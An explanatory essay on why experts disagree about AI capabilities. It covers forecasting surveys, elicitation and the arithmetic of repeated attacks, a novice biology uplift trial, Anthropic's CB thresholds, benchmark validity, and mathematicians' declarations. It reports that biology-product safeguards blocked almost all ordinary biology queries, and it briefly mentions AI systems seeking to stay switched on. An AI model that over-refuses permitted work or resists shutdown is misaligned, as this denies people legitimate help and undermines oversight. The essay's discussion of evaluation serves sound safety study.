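Experts may disagree because they have used different tools. PolicyViz's *Many Researchers Use AI. Most Want Their Professional Associations to Help* (2026) cites Anthropic's February and March 2026 survey of 1,260 social scientists. More than 80% had tried chatbots in their research, but only 20% had adopted coding agents. Two sociologists can therefore both say that they use AI when one has seen a chatbot answer questions and the other has watched a coding agent clean a dataset and run the analysis.

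Opinions based on old models also go out of date quickly. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* remarked in June 2025 that language models still couldn't beat Pokémon, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came 17 months later.

The forecasting panel shows little sign that experts are converging as they all see the same progress. In summer 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how AI's impact by 2040 would rank on a scale where credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and the rise of humans 10. It asked again in April and May 2026, after nine months of rapid progress. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06. About 74% of participants stayed within one point of their first answer, 15% raised their score by more than that, and 11% lowered it by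 more than that. One point is the difference between credit cards and electricity, so people who stayed within one point may still have changed their minds considerably.

Even careful forecasts can go out of date quickly. In the same wave, the median expert predicted that the longest 80% time horizon would be 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. This is METR's measure of how long a task an agent can usually complete. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

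It's hard to tell how much experience with AI shapes experts' opinions of it, because people who expect AI to be useful are more likely to spend months learning to use it. An experiment could randomly assign some experts to work with a current agent for a month, then compare their opinions with those of experts who didn't.

### Money, reputation and values

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted AI systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel's median expert expected much slower progress. People often explain a rival's opinion by their financial interests, and Amodei's company does benefit when investors believe him. But he also sees its models before anyone outside the company does, and both could have made him more optimistic.

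If money were the main reason, people who work in the industry should be more optimistic than academics, but the panel found no clear sign of that. The test is weak because only 20 of the panel's 76 industry experts worked for one of five leading AI companies.

*Michael I. Jordan on AI* (Cerf, 2026), an interview for the newspaper Libération, quotes Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, as calling superintelligence "a science-fiction term". Jordan blames the alarm about it on a Silicon Valley milieu of naive 25-year-olds, many without an engineering background, who talk about such ideas constantly. He says that when they resign in protest, they get attention and feel virtuous, and they already have their stock options. This can't explain why Geoffrey Hinton, who is older than Jordan and at least as distinguished in the same field, has warned that intelligent machines could endanger civilization.

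Explanations of this kind can also be used against the people who offer them. Jordan has argued since at least 2019 that people should treat AI as an economic matter, and he now heads a research chair on markets and learning. Alarm about superintelligence therefore draws attention away from his own subject, though that doesn't make him wrong.

Good Judgment, a company built on skilled human forecasters, disputed the institute's summary of when such forecasters expect AI to beat them. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), the company rejects the word "bullish" and says that the full report gives a very different picture. Good Judgment has an obvious stake in human forecasting, and the institute has one in its own benchmark, ForecastBench. Readers who suspect either of bias can check the full report.

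It is harder to check whether experts disagree because of their values. Severin Field asked people when humanity should build AGI, and their answers correlated with their beliefs about how it would behave. Those who wanted it soon tended to agree that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", averaging 3.4 out of 5, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Their preferences may have shaped these beliefs, but the influence could equally run the other way, since anyone who thinks a badly behaved AI can't be turned off has a good reason not to want AGI.

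He himself emphasizes how little many experts know about the research. Only 21% of his respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals will tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew it better were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Worried people also have more reason to read about the subject, which could partly explain the correlation. When he gave respondents short texts on AI, some of them warnings by well-known writers, hardly any changed their minds.

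### How much disagreement remains once terms are fixed

The most popular explanation for the disagreement is that experts use different definitions, and they do. Severin Field counted a system as AGI if it was better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The forecasting panel's eighth wave required it to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A system that revolutionized physics but was a mediocre bookkeeper would meet Field's definition but not the panel's. Bender argues that even the term "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, in which case asking whether "AI" is intelligent is a bad question.

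RAND's commentary predicted that people would argue for years about whether language models can make discoveries. Researchers would produce increasingly impressive results with AI, some experts would call them groundbreaking and others obvious, and nobody could say how much credit the model deserved. The prediction was about half right. Nobody seriously disputes that the Riemann proof is correct, but mathematicians still argue about credit and about what anyone has learned from it.

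Experts in the forecasting panel disagreed even when they answered the same precise question, so differing definitions probably don't explain all of the disagreement. In August and September 2025, the panel estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially assist in solving one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said at least 81%, and another quarter said 30% or less. The Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems, was proved 14 months later. This favours the optimists, though a single event can't show who forecasts best in general.

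People can read even a carefully worded question in different ways. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked its panel to predict how the panel's own members would describe the pace of AI progress in 2030. The institute first reported these predictions as if they were the probability of rapid progress, an error discussed in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. It then revised the report.

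A survey can also fix its terms by telling every respondent which future to assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes the panel's ninth wave, from May and June 2026, which asked about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert put the chance that AI causes such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work. Two people who agree about how dangerous a given ability is could therefore give risks that differ by a factor of five, because they expect different abilities. Some disagreement remained within each scenario, partly over whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting first. The institute's summary has no breakdown by field.

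The most direct method is what psychologists call adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the question that divides them. Rosenberg and colleagues at the institute tried this with 22 people in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The concerned side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical side put it at 0.12%. Together they searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

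Resolving a crux narrows a disagreement only under certain conditions. Suppose an optimist gives an 80% chance that a model will run a whole research project unaided by 2030, and a sceptic gives 20%. They consider a test that a model will take next year.

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the model passes the test | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of the unaided project if it passes | 85% | 60% |
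| Chance of the unaided project if it fails | 35% | 10% |
| Chance of the unaided project overall | 80% | 20% |

The bottom row is calculated from the others, so the optimist's figure is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80%. The two are 60 points apart now but will be 25 points apart after the test, whatever the result. The gap narrows because they expect different results. If both thought the model had a 50% chance of passing, the gap after the test would still average 60 points, unless one result made them swap sides. So a good crux is a question on which the two would bet against each other.

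Rosenberg's participants found few questions whose answers would do much to narrow their disagreement. Answering one of the best would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20, and neither side changed its forecast much during the exercise. The two sides were closer when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of harms, such as a collapse in population or well-being. The sceptics put the chance of such an outcome at 30% and the concerned side put it at 40%. Much of the original gap was therefore about how soon things might go badly wrong, and in what way.

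The concerned participants were all specialists in the subject, while the sceptics were mainly generalists with excellent forecasting records. The organizers chose people because they disagreed, so the exercise can't establish that background caused the disagreement, even though it looks that way. The exercise was also about risk over a century. Disputes about what a model can do today should be easier to narrow, because someone can test the model now.

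A good first test would extend Mitchell's dishwasher example to photographs of 50 appliances that don't quite match their instructions. Bender, Mitchell, Anandkumar and Gopnik would each write down beforehand how many a current model will get right. If their numbers were similar, they would mostly be disagreeing about the word "intelligence". If Anandkumar wrote 48 and Bender wrote 15, they would be disagreeing about what the model can do, and the test could settle that.

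## How the differing standards distort capability assessments

Suppose a model finds the right button on 48 of 50 appliances. Someone who wants help with a dishwasher will be pleased, but a company that services gas boilers will worry about the two failures. If the task were opening locked doors, even 2 successes in 50 could be too many, because a burglar may need to open only one.

Each field's standard suits the decisions its members usually make, but it can mislead people who use it for other decisions. Someone who judges a model by its best work, as mathematicians tend to, may trust its advice about a lease because it proved a famous theorem. A judge is right to reject a brief over one fake case, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the fake that the model can't analyse a legal problem, which is a separate ability. People who rely on success rates may mistake an average for an upper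 limit, and assume from a model's 5% success rate in a test that nobody could get much more out of it.

### Repeated attempts at something dangerous

A low success rate is little comfort if people can keep trying. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of breaking into a computer system on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts (pass@300, in programmers' terms) is

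$$1-0.99^{300}\approx 0.95.$$

An evaluator could accurately report that a model fails 99% of the time, but an attacker who ran it 300 times would still probably break in.

The calculation assumes that failures hinder the attacker little and that a success is easy to recognize. Both assumptions are plausible for a break-in, unless the failures alert somebody. They are less plausible in biology, where one attempt can take weeks of laboratory work. If the 1% success rate is an average over many systems, retrying on one system may be useless, but the attacker could try 300 different systems.

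The same arithmetic applies to failures when judging whether a model is safe to deploy. If an assistant does something harmful in one conversation out of 10,000, its average is excellent, but a million conversations a day will include about 100 harmful ones.

Testers often see no successes at all, and then have to decide how much that rules out. The highest success rate $p$ that would still produce $n$ independent failures in a row 5% of the time satisfies

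$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

By what statisticians call the rule of three, a model that fails all 100 trials could still have a true success rate of about 3%. A model with that rate would succeed at least once in another 100 attempts 95% of the time. So 100 failed trials are weak reassurance about an attacker who will make 100 attempts, and almost none about one who will make 10,000.

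The 3% is the edge of what the test allows, not the best guess. But even a person who began by considering every success rate equally likely would, after 100 failures, see about a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts. (That starting point is generous to the model. Someone with good reasons to expect failure would give a lower figure.)

### Why a failed test is weak evidence of inability

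The rule of three also assumes that the tester used the model as well as an attacker would. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, computing power and retries used to get a model's best performance. Poor elicitation can make a capable model look incapable.

In May 2026 Claude Opus 4.7 had one attempt at each of the 100 research-level questions in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* and answered 13 correctly. When it had 20 attempts at each, it answered 44 correctly at least once, although only 15% of its runs were right. It solved 19 of those 44 in three or fewer of the 20 attempts, so a tester who allowed a single attempt would probably have decided that most of those 19 were beyond it.

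Access to tools also affected scores. In September, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 90 of the questions when it could run code and 68 when it couldn't, because without code it spent its token budget on repeated web searches. But in the spring, older models had done worse with code because they tried brute-force calculations that ran out of time. A tester therefore can't assume that enabling every tool gives the best result. Using a stronger model also doesn't always make up for allowing fewer attempts. There were four questions that no newer model solved in its one attempt, but weaker models had already solved two of them when they had 20 attempts.

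A success shows that the model can do the task under the test's conditions, but a failure shows only that those conditions weren't enough. Failure becomes stronger evidence that the model can't do the task as the tester tries more prompts, tools and retries. The reasonable point to stop depends on the inductive risk, which here is the harm that would come from wrongly concluding that the model can't do the task.

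Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which further complicates tests of dangerous abilities. A model that refuses every question in a weapons test scores zero whether or not it knows the answers. Anthropic therefore ran much of its biology testing of Claude Mythos 5.1 on a version without the usual safeguards, though even that version sometimes refused.

Extensive effort to elicit a model's best performance isn't right for every purpose. A law firm that wants to know whether a tool will help its staff should test it with the prompts they actually write.

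### Novices in a real laboratory

By mid-2025, models were outscoring experts on several written tests of laboratory biology, and people feared that a model could guide an amateur through making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public attempt to test this with people in a physical laboratory.

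The study recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but not AI, while the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone towards stated goals with no instructions on how to reach them. The main measure was how many people completed three tasks that stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing an engineered virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group they came from.

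| | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.15 |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% | 2.25 |
| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 0.79 |

The result doesn't show that AI was useless. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. That range includes both of the ratios people expected, so the trial couldn't exclude an effect of the size it was designed to detect. Too few people finished for a precise comparison. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial like this would detect a doubling of the odds of success only 36% of the time.

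The trial provides better evidence of how often novices succeed than of how much AI helps them. Since 4 of 77 people succeeded, the success rate for similar novices with those models is unlikely to be above about 13%, far below the 40% in the plan. The trial also rules out a tenfold improvement.

A single success with AI wouldn't have shown much here, even though the ability is dangerous, because four people completed the sequence with AI and five completed it without. One success is enough when nobody could do the task without the model. When some people can, evaluators need a comparison group to find out what the model added.

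AI looked more helpful when the researchers measured partial progress, with the AI group ahead at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked. In cell culture, 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard for significance. The AI group also finished about six days sooner. Pooling all five tasks in the trial, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned one.

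The 2.62 is an upper limit on the average effect for people like these participants using models from mid-2025, not on how much AI can help any one person. Some participants hardly used the models, while others used 1.4 million tokens, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. A more skilled user might have got much more help from the same models.

The trial offers only mixed support for that idea. People who used the models more were not significantly better at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Sterile technique may be easier to learn by watching someone. For DNA assembly, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and reagents, and novices had little chance of noticing. Hong and colleagues warn against reading their result as a worst case. Newer models could make the work easier, but a real attacker would also have to obtain the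 materials and set up a laboratory, both of which the trial provided.

### Anthropic's two biology thresholds

Written tests give a very different impression. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about laboratory virology and includes images, experts average 0.221. Anthropic reported a score of 0.58 for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The test measures something the model is unusually good at, so the score doesn't show that it could guide an amateur more than twice as well as a virologist could. Experts wrote the questions, and an amateur whose cell culture is failing may not know what to ask or which answer to distrust. The score does make it harder to argue that a lack of written knowledge holds the models back.

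Anthropic bases its safeguards on two thresholds. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use known chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would need to develop new weapons of this kind.

Anthropic says that nobody can be fully confident whether Mythos 5.1 meets CB-1, and it applies the safeguards anyway, so doubt is enough to trigger them. This caution also restricts ordinary biologists. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and approved organizations can get Mythos with looser safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos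 5.2* (2026). Whether it can help with biology therefore depends on whether the question is about the underlying model or the product most people use.

Anthropic firmly concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not meet CB-2, although it kept the wider biology restrictions it had chosen for Mythos 5. It relied heavily on a few experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median was 2, meaning the model saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. None of the experts put it at the level of a world-leading expert. Their complaints included unoriginal ideas, poor strategic judgment, and figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses.

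In one exercise, by contrast, five biologists with doctorates, each paired with a specialist in using AI, planned how to protect crops from an engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of the plant-disease specialists from those of the general microbiologists, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. The model seems to have replaced a good deal of expertise, though not the kind in the definition, which only a handful of world-leading experts have.

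Critics could accuse Anthropic of dismissing an ability because of unrelated failures. Whether the failures are unrelated depends on the user. A novice will copy a dose that is wrong by a factor of ten, while a well-resourced team presumably employs people who would notice, and Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors. Anthropic answers that some of the errors take significant expertise to catch, and that the model is supposed to replace that expertise. This answer is fair for failures of strategic judgment and originality, since a team developing a new weapon would need both, but it is weaker for arithmetic slips.

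*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and there is no sign that Anthropic asked an outside group to check the judgment. The reviewers also suspect poor elicitation in a test of RNA design. People were allowed two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens, worth about $50. The reviewers estimate that people had two to ten times the model's resources.

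Anthropic has again judged several models to be below CB-2. In June 2026 it called this a "much less clear judgment" for Mythos 5 than for earlier models. In September Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 put that model below CB-2 too, because several of the disqualifying weaknesses hadn't improved. In November Anthropic decided the same about Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that experts would need 15 working days to reproduce what teams had done with Mythos 5.2 in a 16-hour exercise, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

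The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. He expects somebody will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance."

His doubt seems justified for two reasons. First, if each model is compared mainly with the one before, a long series of modest gains never looks alarming, even though ten successive 20% gains amount to a sixfold improvement. Second, a test before release can include only the elicitation techniques known at the time, so a better harness invented three months later could make the result obsolete without any change to the model.

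With a single final threshold, every missing piece of evidence counts in favour of "not crossed". As a partial remedy, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that companies commit in advance to several lower levels. Partial evidence would then trigger extra precautions, and a company would have to justify not taking them. Somebody would still have to judge whether a model had reached a level, but it would be harder to change the levels after seeing the results. Thresholds do change at present, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* from August 2026 lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

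### What a benchmark score measures

The gap between the virology test and the laboratory is a problem of construct validity, which is also common outside biology. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they were supposed to measure, but 48% of those definitions were contested, so only about two benchmarks in five had a definition that most researchers would accept. Just over half offered any evidence of validity, fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

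One example is competition problems written for people without calculators. The setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on those problems wouldn't predict how it copes with awkward numbers. Each question is sound, but together they are an unrepresentative sample of the ability that people infer from the score.

The review stops at 2024, and these percentages are less exact than they look because two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately (a kappa-type score of 0.52). If experts struggle to agree on what a benchmark measures, a reader who sees only the score is unlikely to do better.

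A benchmark's official answers are sometimes wrong. In May 2026, before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, an AI-assisted review found fatal errors in about a third of its problems. If a fatal error means that no correct solution matches the official answer, a perfect mathematician would have scored about 67% on the old version. Anyone who took a score in the sixties as a sign of how much mathematics models still couldn't do was partly counting the benchmark's errors as the models' failures.

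The Leipzig organizers had similar trouble on a smaller scale. An AI review of their questions led them to make 12 revisions and remove three questions. They later corrected four more answers, three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Using models to check the exam that tests them clearly works, but it could also bias the results. Question-setters look hardest at the questions that models get "wrong", and the Leipzig organizers gave the unsolved ones an extra review. An error that the models share with the answer key attracts no attention, so corrections will tend to raise scores.

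Even with a perfect answer key, two models with the same score may have different abilities. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers on two large sets of multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Models with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the MMLU-Pro questions. Among the top models (above 60% accuracy), the range was 16% to 38%. These answers come from older models, and disagreement must shrink as scores approach 100%, since two models that are always right can't disagree.

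The low end of that range is also a concern. Suppose two models each answer 70% of the questions correctly and give different answers on only 16%. They agree on the other 84%, but both can be right on at most 70%, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 14%. Someone who used one model to check the other would miss all of those mistakes.

The disagreements can change the results of research. Yang and Wang had eight models grade the essays from a trial of a school reading programme. The programme's estimated effect was 0.44 with human graders but ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 with the models, depending only on which model graded the essays. When they did the same with a study of Russian television news, using some of the models reversed its conclusion.

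A more accurate grader can give a worse estimate of a drug's effect. In a simulated drug study where the true effect on side effects is 1.0, a grader that mislabels 15% of the patients' records at random produces an estimate of 0.62. Two graders with nearly 94% accuracy give estimates further from the truth. One mostly misses side effects among patients who took the new drug and gives 0.37, which makes the drug look safer than it is. The other mostly misses them in the comparison group and gives 1.43. A hospital that chose among the three by accuracy would reject the one with the closest estimate. To find the problem, it would need to check a sample of records by hand from each group of patients separately.

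## How findings about model abilities reach policymakers

A hospital that doubts its AI grader can check it against a sample of patients' records, but a minister who hears that AI can do research mathematics has to rely on people who shortened the finding before passing it on. Researchers summarize an experiment in an abstract, a press office shortens the abstract into an announcement, and a journalist reduces the announcement to a headline. The conditions under which the finding holds are easily lost in this process, because a sentence without them is shorter and still sounds complete.

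### The Leiden Declaration

On June 2, 2026, 16 researchers published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which includes advice to governments. It grew out of a workshop in Leiden, the Netherlands, the previous September, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Tao (2026), who commented on an early version but wasn't one of the drafters, wrote that mathematicians needed the declaration because they had left most of their values unstated. This did little harm while they ran their own field, but somebody can now set an AI to pursue the few goals they had told the public about, such as solving open problems, at the expense of the rest.

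The drafters say that proofs give mathematicians the highest degree of certainty and help them understand why a result is true. They worry that AI produces plausible arguments that are hard to tell from correct ones. They think this concern applies even to proofs written in code, because people can mistranslate between the code and the mathematics. They want every result to have human authors who take credit for it and answer for its correctness, and they object that models often don't cite the work they draw on.

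The mathematicians' declaration makes a more specific complaint about industry than most of the coverage suggested. It says that companies announce results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, and on a schedule set by the market. The Next Web's *The world's mathematicians just issued a formal declaration* repeats one of its examples, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three Mathematical Olympiad problems in 2024. The company took more than a year to publish its methods in a peer-reviewed venue. The declaration adds that such publicity misleads people by treating success at particular mathematical tasks as a measure of how well a commercial product reasons in general. This objection is about construct validity, so it could hold even if every announced proof is correct.

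The advice to policymakers in Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration* begins "Don't believe the hype", on the grounds that the industry has a strong commercial incentive to overstate what its products can do. The declaration then calls for much more public oversight of AI companies and for investment in public computing, to keep power from becoming concentrated in private hands.

### "Don't believe the hype"

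The news agency AFP built its story around the first line of that advice, and The Star published it as *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities*. According to the story, the mathematicians were warning governments about the hype over AI's "maths abilities". But the drafters had written about the capabilities of products in general, and part of their complaint was that companies use success in mathematics to sell models for other things. A reader could easily conclude that models were bad at mathematics, although one had disproved the unit distance conjecture two weeks earlier.

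The story also leaves out the requests for oversight and public computing. An official who hears only that companies exaggerate may decide that there is less to regulate, although the drafters wanted more regulation.

Other outlets emphasized different themes. The Next Web's headline was about companies using mathematicians' work without permission. Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration sparks global debate on the future of mathematics and AI* lists many more, including a New York Times headline about urging caution and a Nature editorial recommending that other fields write rules too. The London Mathematical Society's *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* plainly summarized the concerns about reliability and attribution. Its summary was more accurate but presumably reached fewer people.

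Michael Harris, one of the drafters, complained about the coverage in *"there's this like massive exogenous force" haunting mathematics*, a post on his blog Silicon Reckoner. The drafters had been discussing the release date for more than a month and had no warning of OpenAI's announcement. But nearly every article mentioned OpenAI's unit distance result, and most of those led with it, so casual readers would have taken the declaration for a frightened reaction. He is right about the timing, but the drafters put a slogan in an otherwise careful document and can hardly have been surprised when journalists picked it out.

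According to the same post, Jim Portegies, who convened the drafters, told a Dutch newspaper that mathematics is useful to AI companies because a model that gets better at it also gets better at reasoning in general. This is compatible with the declaration, since practice at mathematics could improve a model's advice about leases even if its mathematics score were a poor measure of how good that advice is. A policymaker would need to know both points, and a headline is too short to explain either.

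### Why Gowers didn't sign

More than 3,000 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by late July. Timothy Gowers, who had been at the workshop, was not among them. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he writes that he is glad it exists and agrees with most of it, but is less confident on several points than its wording suggests.

He thought unreliable proofs were less of a problem than at the time of the workshop, because the best models made things up less often and software had become better at translating proofs into Lean. He had just used such software to translate a complicated paper without needing to know any Lean. He also doubted the recommendation to "affirm the humanity of authorship". People had explained the unit distance proof beautifully, and the model had used earlier human mathematics, but he didn't think any human should get credit for the solution.

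He expects the ownership of theorems to matter less in the longer run. If one person gets a model to solve an important problem in a single attempt, and another works out what the solution means and explains it, he thinks the second should get most of the credit. He fears most that people will stop spending the years it takes to become experts, leaving a huge literature that nobody understands.

Gowers agreed that hype could be a problem but ranked it below some of the others, since there is "no shortage of people publicly (and rightly) pointing that out." People who read mathematicians' blogs probably do see those objections, but a government official may see an announcement the day it is made and never come across the correction.

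### Two letters in September

Three months after the declaration, mathematicians seemed to tell the public the opposite. On September 11, Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners signed a statement that he posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They wrote that language models could now "solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics", and that the companies' race to do so was harming the field. Five days later, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president. Green (2026) introduced their letter in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, where he responded to the suspicion that talk of danger is "just hype from the AI companies". He argued that mathematicians could see the speed of development for themselves and that people should be very worried about it.

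The two messages were compatible, because a company can exaggerate what its product will do for a customer while the underlying models improve at an alarming rate. Someone following the headlines, though, might think the profession had changed its mind about whether the models worked. There was some new evidence that they did. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) records that on August 1 OpenAI announced results on ten more problems, including sphere packing and a central question about infinite groups. The Navier–Stokes proof followed on September 8.

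Tao's own views are easy to misread in the same way. Howlett (2026) notes in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline* that Tao appeared in an OpenAI promotional video but was more concerned by September, a few months later. Tao thought the companies' conduct had worsened as they raced to build powerful autonomous systems regardless of their value to society. His enthusiasm fell as the models became more capable, so an adviser who used it to gauge their abilities would have thought they were getting worse. Harris had already told AFP that it wasn't healthy to treat Tao as the voice of mathematics.

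### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also commission their own summaries. The best known is the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed. They describe the evidence and leave policy choices to governments.

The second edition calls the abilities of AI systems "jagged", much as Nguyen does. Leading systems solved Olympiad problems and did well on hard science questions but failed at some tasks that look simple. Bengio and colleagues also warn of an evaluation gap, meaning that pre-release test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice.

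"Jagged" is a fair description of a model's abilities and a useful corrective to a single score, but it gives an official little help with a particular decision. A tax office that wants a model to draft letters needs to know whether it drafts letters well. It would be more useful to tell the office that the model passed on 95 of 100 similar letters and quoted the wrong deadline in the other five.

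An annual report also goes out of date quickly. The 2026 edition appeared five months before the Jacobian counterexample and nine months before the Riemann proof. Forecasters have also struggled to keep up, and the expert panel's prediction for the end of 2026 nearly came true before the survey closed. Bengio's team has published shorter updates between editions, which helps. Putting the tested model's name and date beside each claim would also help readers see which claims are probably out of date.

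The report calls the wider difficulty the "evidence dilemma". Abilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait.

### How much evidence to wait for

Researchers disagree about how governments should handle this dilemma. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), Bommasani, Arora and colleagues argue that policy should rest on credible evidence and be designed to produce more of it. They want governments to encourage companies to test models before release, require them to disclose more about safety, protect outside researchers who examine models in good faith, and monitor harm after release.

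*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) accepts that evidence is irreplaceable, but argues that if regulators may act only on very strong evidence, they will systematically neglect some risks. Harms that are new or hard to measure will look less real than familiar ones, and companies hold much of the relevant data and choose what to release. The paper also notes that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence in order to delay regulation.

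A small calculation shows what a high standard of proof can imply. If a precaution costs $C$ and would prevent a harm of size $H$ that has probability $p$, it is worth taking when

$$pH>C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H}.$$

If a precaution costs $10 million and would prevent a harm costing $500 million, it is worth taking whenever the probability of harm is above 2%. An official who insists on being 95% sure is acting as if the harm would cost only about $10.5 million. Scientists have good reasons for wanting 95% certainty before they announce a discovery, but those reasons are unrelated to what the precaution costs.

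The formula leaves out many things the cautious side cares about. It assumes that the precaution works, but a badly designed rule may cost $10 million and prevent nothing. It also assumes that the choice must be made now or never. If a month of testing for $100,000 would settle the question, and little could go wrong in that month, testing first would be better. Nobody knows $p$ either, and the argument is usually about its value.

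The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger turned out to be real. To judge how often a demand for more evidence is a mistake, one would also have to count the feared harms that never happened and the rules that governments later regretted. This is another example of the selection effect, and counting only the false alarms would be just as misleading.

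The two groups recommend rather similar things. Casper and colleagues list 15 goals for regulation, and they too mostly want governments to find out more, through documentation, outside assessment and incident reports. Such rules are easier to defend under uncertainty than a ban, since they do relatively little harm if the danger proves imaginary. The groups mainly disagree about what should happen while the evidence is still coming in. Someone has to bear the risk in the meantime, and Casper and colleagues don't want it to fall on the public by default. That seems right for severe and irreversible harms, but waiting is usually fine when the harm is small or reversible, as when a drafting tool writes clumsy letters.

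The Leiden slogan needs similar care. Companies have an incentive to overstate how useful their models are, and also to understate how dangerous they are. An official should therefore discount a company's boast about its model's abilities more than its admission that the model might help someone do harm. (The discount shouldn't be total in either case, because a company that wants to seem powerful can boast about danger too.)

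### The climate panel's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science for governments, has spent decades on the problem of how to word uncertain findings. It uses two separate scales. One expresses confidence in a finding, from "very low" to "very high", and depends on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. The other expresses the probability of an outcome and has fixed meanings:

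| Term | Intended probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The scales are separate because a probability can rest on good or bad evidence. Someone who has studied a coin for a year and someone who has never seen it may both give heads a 50% chance, but only the first has much reason to be confident in that figure.

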